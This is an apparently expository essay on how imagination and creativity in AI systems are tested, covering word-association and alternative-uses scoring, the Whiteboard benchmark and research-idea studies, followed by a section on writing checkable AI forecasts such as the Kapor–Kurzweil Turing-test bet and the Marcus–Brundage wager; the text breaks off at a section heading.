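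A suitable test would change the rewards an agent predicts without giving it time to practise. Suppose Dreamer has learned to turn left in a maze to collect coins, ignoring a gem on the right. The testers then retrain only the world model's reward predictor, so that it predicts a penalty for coins. A person told about the penalty would imagine both routes and turn right at the first attempt. Dreamer would keep turning left until its actor had trained on new simulated sequences. Psychologists test rats in a similar way, by making a food unpleasant and checking whether the rats still press the lever that delivers it.

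Some other agents would have a better chance of passing. MuZero, from Google DeepMind, uses a learned model to compare possible moves before it makes one, so a change in the predicted rewards could affect its next move. To match human simulation more fully, an agent would also have to correctly predict the results of actions that its records don't contain. Testers could check this by starting the real environment several times from the same state, trying a different unfamiliar sequence of actions each time, and comparing the results with the world model's predictions.

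## Testing creative imagination

A prediction about a maze or a falling ball can be compared with what happens, but a request for a new idea has no single right answer. Testers of creative imagination therefore have to score how new an idea is and how well it suits the task. Most tests measure newness much better than suitability.

### Uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Test, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, for which "build a house" is a typical answer and "use it as a paperweight" is a more creative one.

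*Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* describes one way to score the test. People had six minutes to list unusual uses for a pen. The researchers counted each person's answers (fluency) and the number of different categories these fell into (flexibility). Three raters also scored the originality of every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged each person's ratings. Suppose someone suggests using a brick as a doorstop, as a paperweight and as a source of red pigment. Their fluency is 3, but their flexibility is 2, because the first two answers rely on the brick's weight. If the answers' average ratings are 2, 2 and 5, the person's originality is 3.

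Some scoring schemes also rate usefulness, according to *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*. Without such a rating, "eat the brick" could earn a high score.

The test works less well for language models. A model can list hundreds of uses in a minute, so its fluency is very weak evidence of imagination. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids this problem by asking for a fixed number of feasible uses for a rope, each in one to five words. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that contamination is a harder problem, because people have published the test and many answers to it online. An answer that few people give in six minutes can still be common in a model's training text.

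### Ten unrelated words

In the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Scoring software keeps the first seven valid words, which leaves room for a few misspellings or proper names. It then looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers based on how people use the word in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

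The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. To calculate it, the software multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lengths. The distance between the words is 1 minus this cosine. Seven words make 21 pairs, so the formula is:

score = 100 × (sum of the 21 distances) / 21

In an example with only three words and made-up embeddings of three numbers each, "cat" is (4, 3, 0), "dog" is (3, 4, 0) and "violin" is (0, 3, 4). Each embedding has a length of √(16 + 9), or 5. The cosine for "cat" and "dog" is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. The distance from "cat" to "violin" is 0.64, and from "dog" to "violin" it is 0.52. The score is 100 × (0.04 + 0.64 + 0.52) / 3 = 40. If "glacier", at (0, 4, −3), replaces "dog", the distances are 0.64, 0.52 and 1.00, and the score rises to 72.

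People usually score higher than this. The average was 80.86 for the 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' sample, although that study used all ten words, which make 45 pairs. People who do well on this task also tend to do well on the Alternative Uses Test.

### Average people and the best people

In the largest recent comparison, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used word lists from 100,000 people and 500 lists from each of many models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models scored above the human average, but no model's average matched that of the top half of people.

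The second result is less favorable to people than it sounds. The researchers picked the top half of people by their scores and then averaged those same scores, whereas each model's average includes its worst lists. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79% of all human scores. GPT-4, on a setting that made its choices more random, averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of human scores but still below the top half's average. A fairer comparison would choose the best people by one list and then score a second list from each of them, because luck raised some of the first scores.

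A model's settings may also matter a lot. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always output its most probable next token.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews research up to June 2026. It reports that models beat the average person on tests of creative imagination in most independent comparisons, by very roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, while the best people still outscored the models in large samples. The models' advantage over the average person is fairly well established, but it is much less clear whether these tests measure creativity in a model.

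### Why random words score well

The Divergent Association Task scores only how far apart words are in meaning. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) scored 500 lists of ten nouns picked at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, using newer embeddings that make scores harder to inflate with rare words. No family of models beat the random lists at any setting, so a high score isn't enough to show creative imagination.

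Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had used a different control, asking the models for any ten words. Every model scored lower than when asked for words that differed. This shows that the models followed the instructions, but not that following them takes creativity.

The task may still have construct validity for people, who can't easily pick at random from a whole dictionary. They start with a word that comes to mind and then have to avoid everything it reminds them of.

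Nakajima and colleagues proposed a version with a cue word, in which the ten words must differ from each other but all relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model passes if its words are on average closer to their cues than random words are. Models that pass are scored, as before, by the distance among their words.

Every model passed this check, and the smaller ones generally scored higher. But the check is only pass or fail, so a model that has passed can gain points by choosing words further from the cue, and the smaller models' words did fit their cues less well. Their lead may therefore come from looser associations rather than better ideas. By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models on the original task and found that larger models scored higher, though the gains shrank as the models grew.

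### Drawings from abstract shapes

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) tested pictures instead of words. They showed 12 abstract shapes, one at a time, to 27 visual artists and 26 other people. Participants had 45 seconds to imagine pictures based on each shape, then listed their ideas and had up to two minutes to draw one.

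The researchers gave the same shapes to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator they had fine-tuned on the human drawings. In one condition, the prompt was "Children monochromatic [idea] drawing", with "[idea]" replaced by a human participant's idea, such as "whale". In the other condition, the prompt contained no idea. Then 255 people, who didn't know where the pictures came from, rated each one's originality, vividness and aesthetics, how much they liked it, and how curious it made them.

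Artists had the highest combined score, 0.42 above non-artists, 0.51 above the generator with human ideas and 0.97 above the generator without them. The gap of 0.09 between non-artists and the generator with human ideas could easily be due to chance.

Rondini and colleagues conclude that image generators are not yet autonomous creative agents. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. It tested one older model that turns captions into pictures, and in the worst condition the caption didn't say what to draw. A person told only to make "a monochrome children's drawing" would have chosen a subject first. In a fairer test, a language model could look at each shape, list several ideas and write the caption. Ratings of aesthetics and liking also depend on drawing skill, which is different from having a good idea.

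The researchers also had GPT-4o rate every picture 30 times. Its ratings were higher than people's and, overall, did not differ significantly between human and AI pictures, so relying on an AI judge would have hidden the study's main result.

### Novelty that the prompt permits

Whiteboard, a benchmark from Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, tries to measure suitability as carefully as novelty. Each prompt states what the model may invent. Anything invented beyond that counts as hallucination, the usual name for material that a model makes up without support. The benchmark covers seven kinds of imagination:

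| Kind | What the model has to do | What it must not invent |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Find unusual uses for an object, or objects with several given properties | Abilities the object lacks |
| Problem solving | Reach a goal with the listed tools | Extra tools |
| Counterfactual | Work out what follows from one impossible premise | More magic |
| Narrative | Write a story from a sheet of facts | Conflicting or unsupported facts |
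| Hypothesis | Propose an explanation from numbered evidence | Evidence that isn't there |
| Code | Solve a programming problem with the usual technique banned | Functions that don't exist |
| Analogy | Apply the relations in one system to another | False facts about the second system |

For each kind, software calculates a raw score and multiplies it by a support check, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the answer keeps to what the prompt permits. For example, a startling story with a raw score of 0.8 and a support check of 0.25 gets a final score of 0.2. A less startling story with a raw score of 0.5 gets a final score of 0.5 if it keeps to all the facts, because its support check is 1. Random invention should therefore score very low, unlike in the Divergent Association Task.

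Deciding what a premise permits is hard, though. In one prompt, footsteps leave a faint glow for a minute, and the task is to give consequences, including indirect ones. One model's answer included floors designed to hide or enhance the glow, and security systems that detect it. Whiteboard rated this answer as breaking the rules to the highest degree, because the premise mentions no such machines. But if footsteps glowed, people would probably build detectors, and ordinary cameras can already detect light. The answer looks more like good counterfactual thinking than extra magic.

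All 79 models answered the same 80 items once each. Two people each rated the same 6,640 outputs for imagination and hallucination (unsupported content). The software's scores agreed reasonably well with their average ratings, with rank correlations of 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination.

Tang and colleagues then checked whether models that score high on a kind of imagination also score high on a kind of hallucination. Seven kinds of imagination, nine kinds of hallucination and three versions of the scores gave 189 correlations. Only 23 remained significant after statistical corrections and controls, and 22 of those were negative. The 22 come from nine distinct pairs, because most pairs appear in more than one version of the scores. In the strongest, models that were good at analogies made fewer false claims about the second system (−0.81). The one positive correlation, between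 analogies and unsupported details, was weak (+0.27).

### Whether imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination

Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination doesn't derive from hallucination and acts as its "antidote". This implies that making a model more imaginative would make it hallucinate less, but they didn't test this. A model that reads instructions carefully will probably both use the permitted material well and avoid the forbidden material, even if neither skill affects the other. When the researchers controlled for general capability, the overall correlation shrank from about −0.41 to −0.09. However, the 22 separate correlations persisted under a similar control. The control may also have shrunk the overall correlation too much, because the measure of capability was partly based on imagination scores.

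The scoring may also build in a negative correlation between imagination and hallucination, because an answer that goes beyond what the prompt permits loses imagination points and gains hallucination points. The strongest correlation, between analogies and false claims, isn't among the surviving correlations for the raw scores. It appears only after the support check or a further adjustment. That adjustment subtracts a multiple of the hallucination score from the imagination score. If the multiple is positive, the subtraction by itself pushes the correlation downwards.

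Tang and colleagues tried to rule out a built-in link by controlling for any measurement that fed into both scores. The main results had no shared measurements, so the control changed almost nothing. But separate measurements can still be linked by definition, as when one measures how much of a story its fact sheet supports and the other measures how much it doesn't. Six negative correlations remained with the raw scores, so the support check can't explain everything, although the raw scores also include some measures of support.

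The human ratings are the best available check, because people gave each output one overall rating for imagination and another for unsupported content. Across models, the correlation between the two ratings was only −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11). The human ratings confirmed that the two scores measure roughly what they should, but did not show that more imaginative models hallucinate less.

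Reliability is another weakness. Differences between items account for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores and differences between models for only 0.41%. The remaining 25.1% or so is noise and models doing unusually well or badly on particular items. Relative reliability indicates how well the ranking of models would hold up with a different set of 80 items, and absolute reliability how well the scores themselves would. Both run from 0 to 1, and they follow from the percentages:

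relative = 0.41 / (0.41 + 25.1/80) = 0.567

absolute = 0.41 / (0.41 + (25.1 + 74.5)/80) = 0.248

Absolute reliability is lower because a new set of items might be easier or harder for every model. By the same formula, a relative reliability of 0.8 would require about 245 items. With 80 items, the researchers could distinguish only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models, so Whiteboard is unsuitable for judging which of two models is more imaginative.

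Low reliability usually weakens correlations, so it doesn't by itself explain the negative ones. But Whiteboard takes both scores from the same answer, so a muddled one can lower the imagination score and raise the hallucination score. Testers could avoid this by measuring imagination on half of the items and hallucination on the other half. To test the "antidote" claim, they would have to train a model to improve one score and see whether the other changes.

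The study is evidence against the idea that a more imaginative model must make more things up. If that were true, positive correlations should have been common, but there was only one. This conclusion applies to imagination that follows a prompt's rules, the only kind that scores well on Whiteboard.

### The same idea many times

A test that scores one answer at a time can't show whether a system gives everyone the same answer. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, 70% of GPT-4's word lists contained "microscope", and more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's contained "ocean". The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists. The study compared one model answering many times with many people answering once, and one person might also repeat themselves over 500 lists. But millions of people may use the same model, so its repetition affects what they all read.

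Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models also give similar answers to each other. They asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and said the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and analysed answers from 43 of the models in the original project. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones, but weaving appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. Of the 12 topics tested, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

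Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured sameness. It treated two answers as convergent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8, and showed that answers to unrelated prompts typically have a similarity of around 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

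Neither study has a usable human comparison, which matters because people might also compare time to a river, as they have since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Better prompts help somewhat. Prompting the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a clear idea. But the variety of ideas, measured as the equivalent number of equally common ideas, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

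### From an idea to a result

An idea can also seem good but fail when someone tries it. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from a language model with those from experts in language processing. According to Tang and colleagues, the model's ideas scored higher for novelty but lower for feasibility.

In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, from either an expert or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. After the ideas were carried out, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, on novelty, on effectiveness and overall. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

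This is a serious problem for any test that only rates ideas. An idea can seem novel because nobody has published it, and sometimes the reason is that it doesn't work. The follow-up covers one research field and uses ideas from a 2024 model, so newer systems may do better. Its method is expensive but easy to copy in fields where ideas take little time or money to carry out, such as cooking or short computer programs.

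### What Boden's types leave unmeasured

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three types of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, such as a metaphor comparing time to a pickpocket. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, such as a new melody in an established style. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

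The Alternative Uses Test and the Divergent Association Task mostly measure the ability to make or avoid familiar connections, so at best they cover a small part of combinational creativity. Whiteboard's analogies are also combinational, and its tasks with fixed tools or banned programming techniques are exploratory. The research ideas in Si and colleagues' studies could have been of any type, but the reviewers didn't classify them by type. Winning a literary prize, which some forecasters use as a criterion, wouldn't show which type of creativity was involved either.

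None of these tests measures transformational creativity, and Whiteboard would penalise it, because an answer that rejects one of the prompt's rules scores low on the support check even if it finds something better. A test could instead give a system a problem that nobody can solve under the stated rules and ask it to change as few of them as possible. Experts would check whether the new rules solve the problem and what else they make possible. Even this would only detect small changes, because the value of a large one may not be clear until other people have worked with it for years.

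## Writing a forecast that can be judged on its date

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a conference that the world now had machines "that think, that learn and that create". He said their abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", they could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Nobody can say whether this forecast came true. "A visible future" sets no deadline, so Simon's supporters could always ask for more time. He also didn't say which of the problems people work on, from raising children to ending wars, would count.

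Simon's claim about the machines of 1957 is no easier to check. He had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, but a critic could accept every fact about that program and still deny that it was thinking.

In the same talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules kept it out. This forecast had a date and named an event anyone could watch for, and by the end of 1967 it was clearly wrong. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Deep Blue relied heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions and could only play chess, so its victory was weak evidence that machines could think.

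### Six choices

The chess match was a proxy, an observable event that stands in for a capacity nobody can observe directly. The written rules that decide whether a forecast came true are its resolution criteria. To write them, a forecaster has to choose:

1. the proxy
2. the threshold, including how reliably the system has to reach it
3. the help the system may have, such as tools or special training, and how much it may cost
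4. the date
5. the judge, who also needs instructions for what to do if nobody runs the test
6. what success would show about the capacity, and what failure would show

People often skip the last choice. Two forecasters can agree about how quickly benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about when AI will match people, if one of them thinks the benchmarks are a poor proxy. The research organisation Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between the forecaster Eli Lifland and the company Mechanize. An accurate forecast of a score won't settle this kind of disagreement unless both sides agree beforehand on what the score would mean.

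Forecasters still publish predictions as vague as Simon's. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, although it normally scores its own predictions a year later. Lee contrasts the report with a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose definition of AGI includes a level of performance at non-physical work and a maximum cost of five times that of a person. The panel's median date was 2050. Because Benaich doesn't define AGI, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year difference reflects disagreement about AI progress rather than different definitions of AGI.

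### A bet due in 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 at stake goes to a charity linked to the winner's side. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), each man explained why he expected to win.

Kapor argued that a judge can ask about anything in human experience, and that a computer has no body, senses or feelings to draw on. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading, but Kapor thought that most knowledge about physical and emotional life is tacit, never put into words, so a machine that had read a whole library would still lack it and a smart judge would find the gaps. Kapor could imagine a computer winning a quiz show, but doubted that one could have the "true imagination" to match everything people can do.

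Kurzweil argued that computing power and brain scanning were both improving exponentially. He expected engineers to learn the brain's operating principles well within 30 years and to build machines that use them. He also said in advance that a machine that passed a properly designed Turing test would have human-level intelligence, because he thought no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could get it through. He did not claim that it would be conscious, since he thought there could be no purely objective test for consciousness.

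Language models have since weakened parts of both arguments. They can write convincingly about grief or the smell of rain, which suggests that text contains more of this knowledge than Kapor expected. But their developers did not build them by scanning brains. Kapor's argument also had a gap from the start, because people can talk convincingly about things that never happened to them. Kurzweil noted that a computer would have to invent a life story to pass, and that some fiction writers can do this.

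Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they agree on form a committee, which chooses three judges and three human "foils". In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, or 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges then label each candidate human or machine and rank the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

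- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

If three generous judges label every candidate human, the computer meets the first condition no matter how badly it did. But it fails the second if they all rank it last.

A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules don't say how many of them the computer has to pass. Suppose the computer is so humanlike that the judges can only guess, and each ranks the candidates at random and labels the lowest one the machine. It would pass a single trial about 56% of the time. In a session of three trials, its chance would be 18% if it needed to pass all three, 59% if it needed two and 92% if it needed one. The committee can still set the number, since its job includes writing the detailed procedures. But two of its three members may be the bettors, and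 by then they will know roughly how good the computers are.

Another rule shows how hard it is to choose wording that will last 27 years. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". This is presumably meant to stop anyone from consulting a machine during the interviews. Read strictly, the rule could also exclude people who do much of their thinking with a chatbot, who were not a consideration in 2002.

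### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much shorter version. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which one was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, 56% of the time.

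| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both candidates at once |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and people recruited online |
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One computer and one person |
| Verdict | Label and rank all four | Pick the human |

The judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over a real person 23% of the time, so some of them probably didn't ask very searching questions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. A judge with two hours could teach the candidate an invented game and see how it plays, or return to a story from the first ten minutes and look for contradictions.

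The researchers also ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. GPT-5 got 59% with a persona, less than GPT-4.5's 73% in the shorter version, but the models and participants were different, so this comparison can't show that the extra time lowered the score. LLaMa was tested in both versions and got 56% each time, which suggests that another ten minutes helped the judges very little. This is some evidence against Kapor, although two hours with a judge chosen for the job could still be much harder for a model.

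The models owed a large part of their success to instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 got 36% and LLaMa 38%. Anyone writing a forecast about the Turing test therefore has to decide whether people may write such instructions for the computer. The rules of the 2002 bet ban any human from being part of the computer but don't mention instructions written beforehand, so a persona is probably allowed.

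Judges tended to take typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a model could do better by hiding what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and less the problem-solving intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. This is a problem for Kurzweil's claim that no tricks would work, at least in a short test. He could reply, without contradicting himself, that a five-minute chat isn't a properly designed test. In 2014, people claimed that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, although accepting the claim would have helped his side, and he expected a long period of dubious claims.

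None of these results decides the bet. Under the rules of Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, will count. In July 2025 its traders gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put much the same question to users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who gave an 85% chance in October 2025. Both groups had to estimate how humanlike computers will be, what kind of judges the committee will choose, and how many trials it will require.

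### Four tests in one question

A forecaster who thinks that no single test is a good proxy for general intelligence can require several, as Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) does. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four criteria that a typical college-educated person should easily meet. The third involves the SAT, an exam for admission to American universities.

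| The system has to | Can testers still check this? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Yes, but someone has to organise one, because the Loebner contest last took place in 2019 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | Yes, but the sentences have been public for years |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on a full SAT mathematics section, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Old exams still exist, but outsiders usually can't check the training data |
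| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Yes, but it is unclear whether a system may have read guides to the game |

A single "unified" system has to meet all four, so four separate programs in one package would not qualify. The system should be able to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

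Because the system must meet every criterion, the forecast is for the date on which it meets the last one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest criterion, since it is the only one with an opponent who is trying to make the system fail. If so, the question is mostly a forecast about the Turing test, and the answer also depends on what kind of Turing test counts, which is uncertain. GPT-4.5 did better than real people in Jones and Bergen's experiment, but someone could object that five minutes with an untrained judge is not enough to show that a system can "reliably" pass.

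The question can resolve without anyone running the tests if the developers credibly state that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. Accepting a statement avoids waiting for a contest that no longer exists, but the answer may then depend on whether a company makes one.

The criteria are a weaker proxy for general ability than they look. Because the question names the four tasks in advance, a developer could train one model on all of them. That model would be unified but might be unable to do a fifth task, so the criteria have the same problem as GPT-4's bar exam score.

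### Why the expected date moved

On 31 August 2025, the median forecast for the Metaculus question was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, about 11 months later, it had moved 16 months further away, to 23 August 2028. Judging from the numbers, forecasters do not seem to have become more pessimistic about AI, despite this shift.

If a parcel is equally likely to arrive on any day from Monday to Friday, the median arrival day is Wednesday. If it hasn't come by Wednesday morning, only Wednesday, Thursday and Friday remain, so the median becomes Thursday. The median moves later because Monday and Tuesday are no longer possible, even though the delivery company hasn't slowed down.

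The same thing happened to the forecast. In August 2025 its middle half ran from 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030, so forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. If the probability was spread evenly between each published quartile and the next, about 36% of the total lay before 26 July 2026. The question was still open on that date, so those earlier dates must be excluded, which moves the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier, so forecasters seem, if anything, to have become more optimistic about the remaining dates.

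This calculation is rough because the quartiles give little detail about the shape of the forecast. Some of the early probability may also have come from forecasts that nobody had updated. The group of forecasters changed between the two dates too, so the new median may partly reflect newcomers, or people who had read the criteria more carefully. To distinguish these causes, Metaculus could follow only the people who forecast on both dates and ask them about each criterion separately.

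### Eight tasks out of ten

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, has tried several times to get optimists to bet. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a wager on AGI. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk did not respond (Fortune, 2022).

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

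1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
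7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

The terms cover all six choices. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. The bettors suggest limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They will agree on a panel of judges, who can take months to decide. They also agree beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

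After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs, Marcus and Brundage specified that the AI has to correctly convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. There is no comparably clear test for "Pulitzer-calibre", and Pulitzer juries often disagree with critics about real books. The judges also have to decide what AI could have done at a reasonable cost, even if nobody has tried it. This is fair to Brundage, because companies may see no profit in some of the tasks and so never attempt them, but it makes the verdict partly a matter of opinion.

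### What the odds require

Only seven of the tasks are below prize level, so Brundage needs at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9 even if AI can do everything else. Suppose each of the seven has a 95% chance and each of the three has a 20% chance, and suppose that success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another. There are three ways to reach eight:

| Easier tasks completed | Prize-level tasks needed | Chance |
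|---|---|---|
| All seven | At least one | 0.698 × 0.488 = 0.341 |
| Six | At least two | 0.257 × 0.104 = 0.027 |
| Five | All three | 0.041 × 0.008 = 0.0003 |

The total is about 37%. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage breaks even when his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. To reach 91% with the seven easier tasks still at 95%, each prize-level task would need a chance of about 73%.

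A better model would probably improve at many of the tasks together, so they are not really independent. If AI becomes capable of either all three prize-level tasks or none of them, Brundage's chance of winning falls to about 20%. If instead it becomes capable of either all seven easier tasks or none of them, while the other three remain independent, his chance rises to about 46%. Both figures are far below 91%, so the bet makes sense at these odds only for someone who thinks prize-level work is likely.

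Brundage may have had other reasons to accept, such as drawing attention to his prediction. Both men have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The odds are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes. The terms include a warning against inferring his beliefs from the odds, because someone who thinks Brundage has almost no chance would gladly take 10 to 1.

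An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from January 2025, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. The same page gave a 99% chance that AI could reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it could convert proofs. The forecasters seem to have expected progress on the easier tasks but doubted that AI would manage the prize-level ones.

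The bet is due at the end of 2027. Brundage agreed to it as a test of his strong confidence in rapid progress, although he also said there should be "brakes" on AI development. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In an October 2025 talk quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and argued that AGI is not close.

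A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general ability because it would require success at very different kinds of work, but a loss would be much harder to interpret. Few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and nobody thinks the rest lack general intelligence. Brundage also loses whether AI completes seven of the tasks or none, so the judges should publish a verdict on each task as well as the winner.

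## Judging and scoring a forecast when its date arrives

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. Alexander won, but people still disagree about what his win shows.

The argument began with DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. Alexander had asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right. It drew most of the shapes and colours but combined them wrongly. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly compositionality. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that Alexander expected a few months of research to fix problems like this. Vitor thought he was being naive. He believed that DALL-E 2 lacked the internal world model needed to follow such a prompt, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building general AI.

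They agreed to test the best image generator available on 1 June 2025, which Alexander would choose, on five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
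5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer known as Gwern would judge. The terms specified a proxy, a threshold, a date and a judge, but not what a win would show about world models.

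### Victory after three months, then after three years

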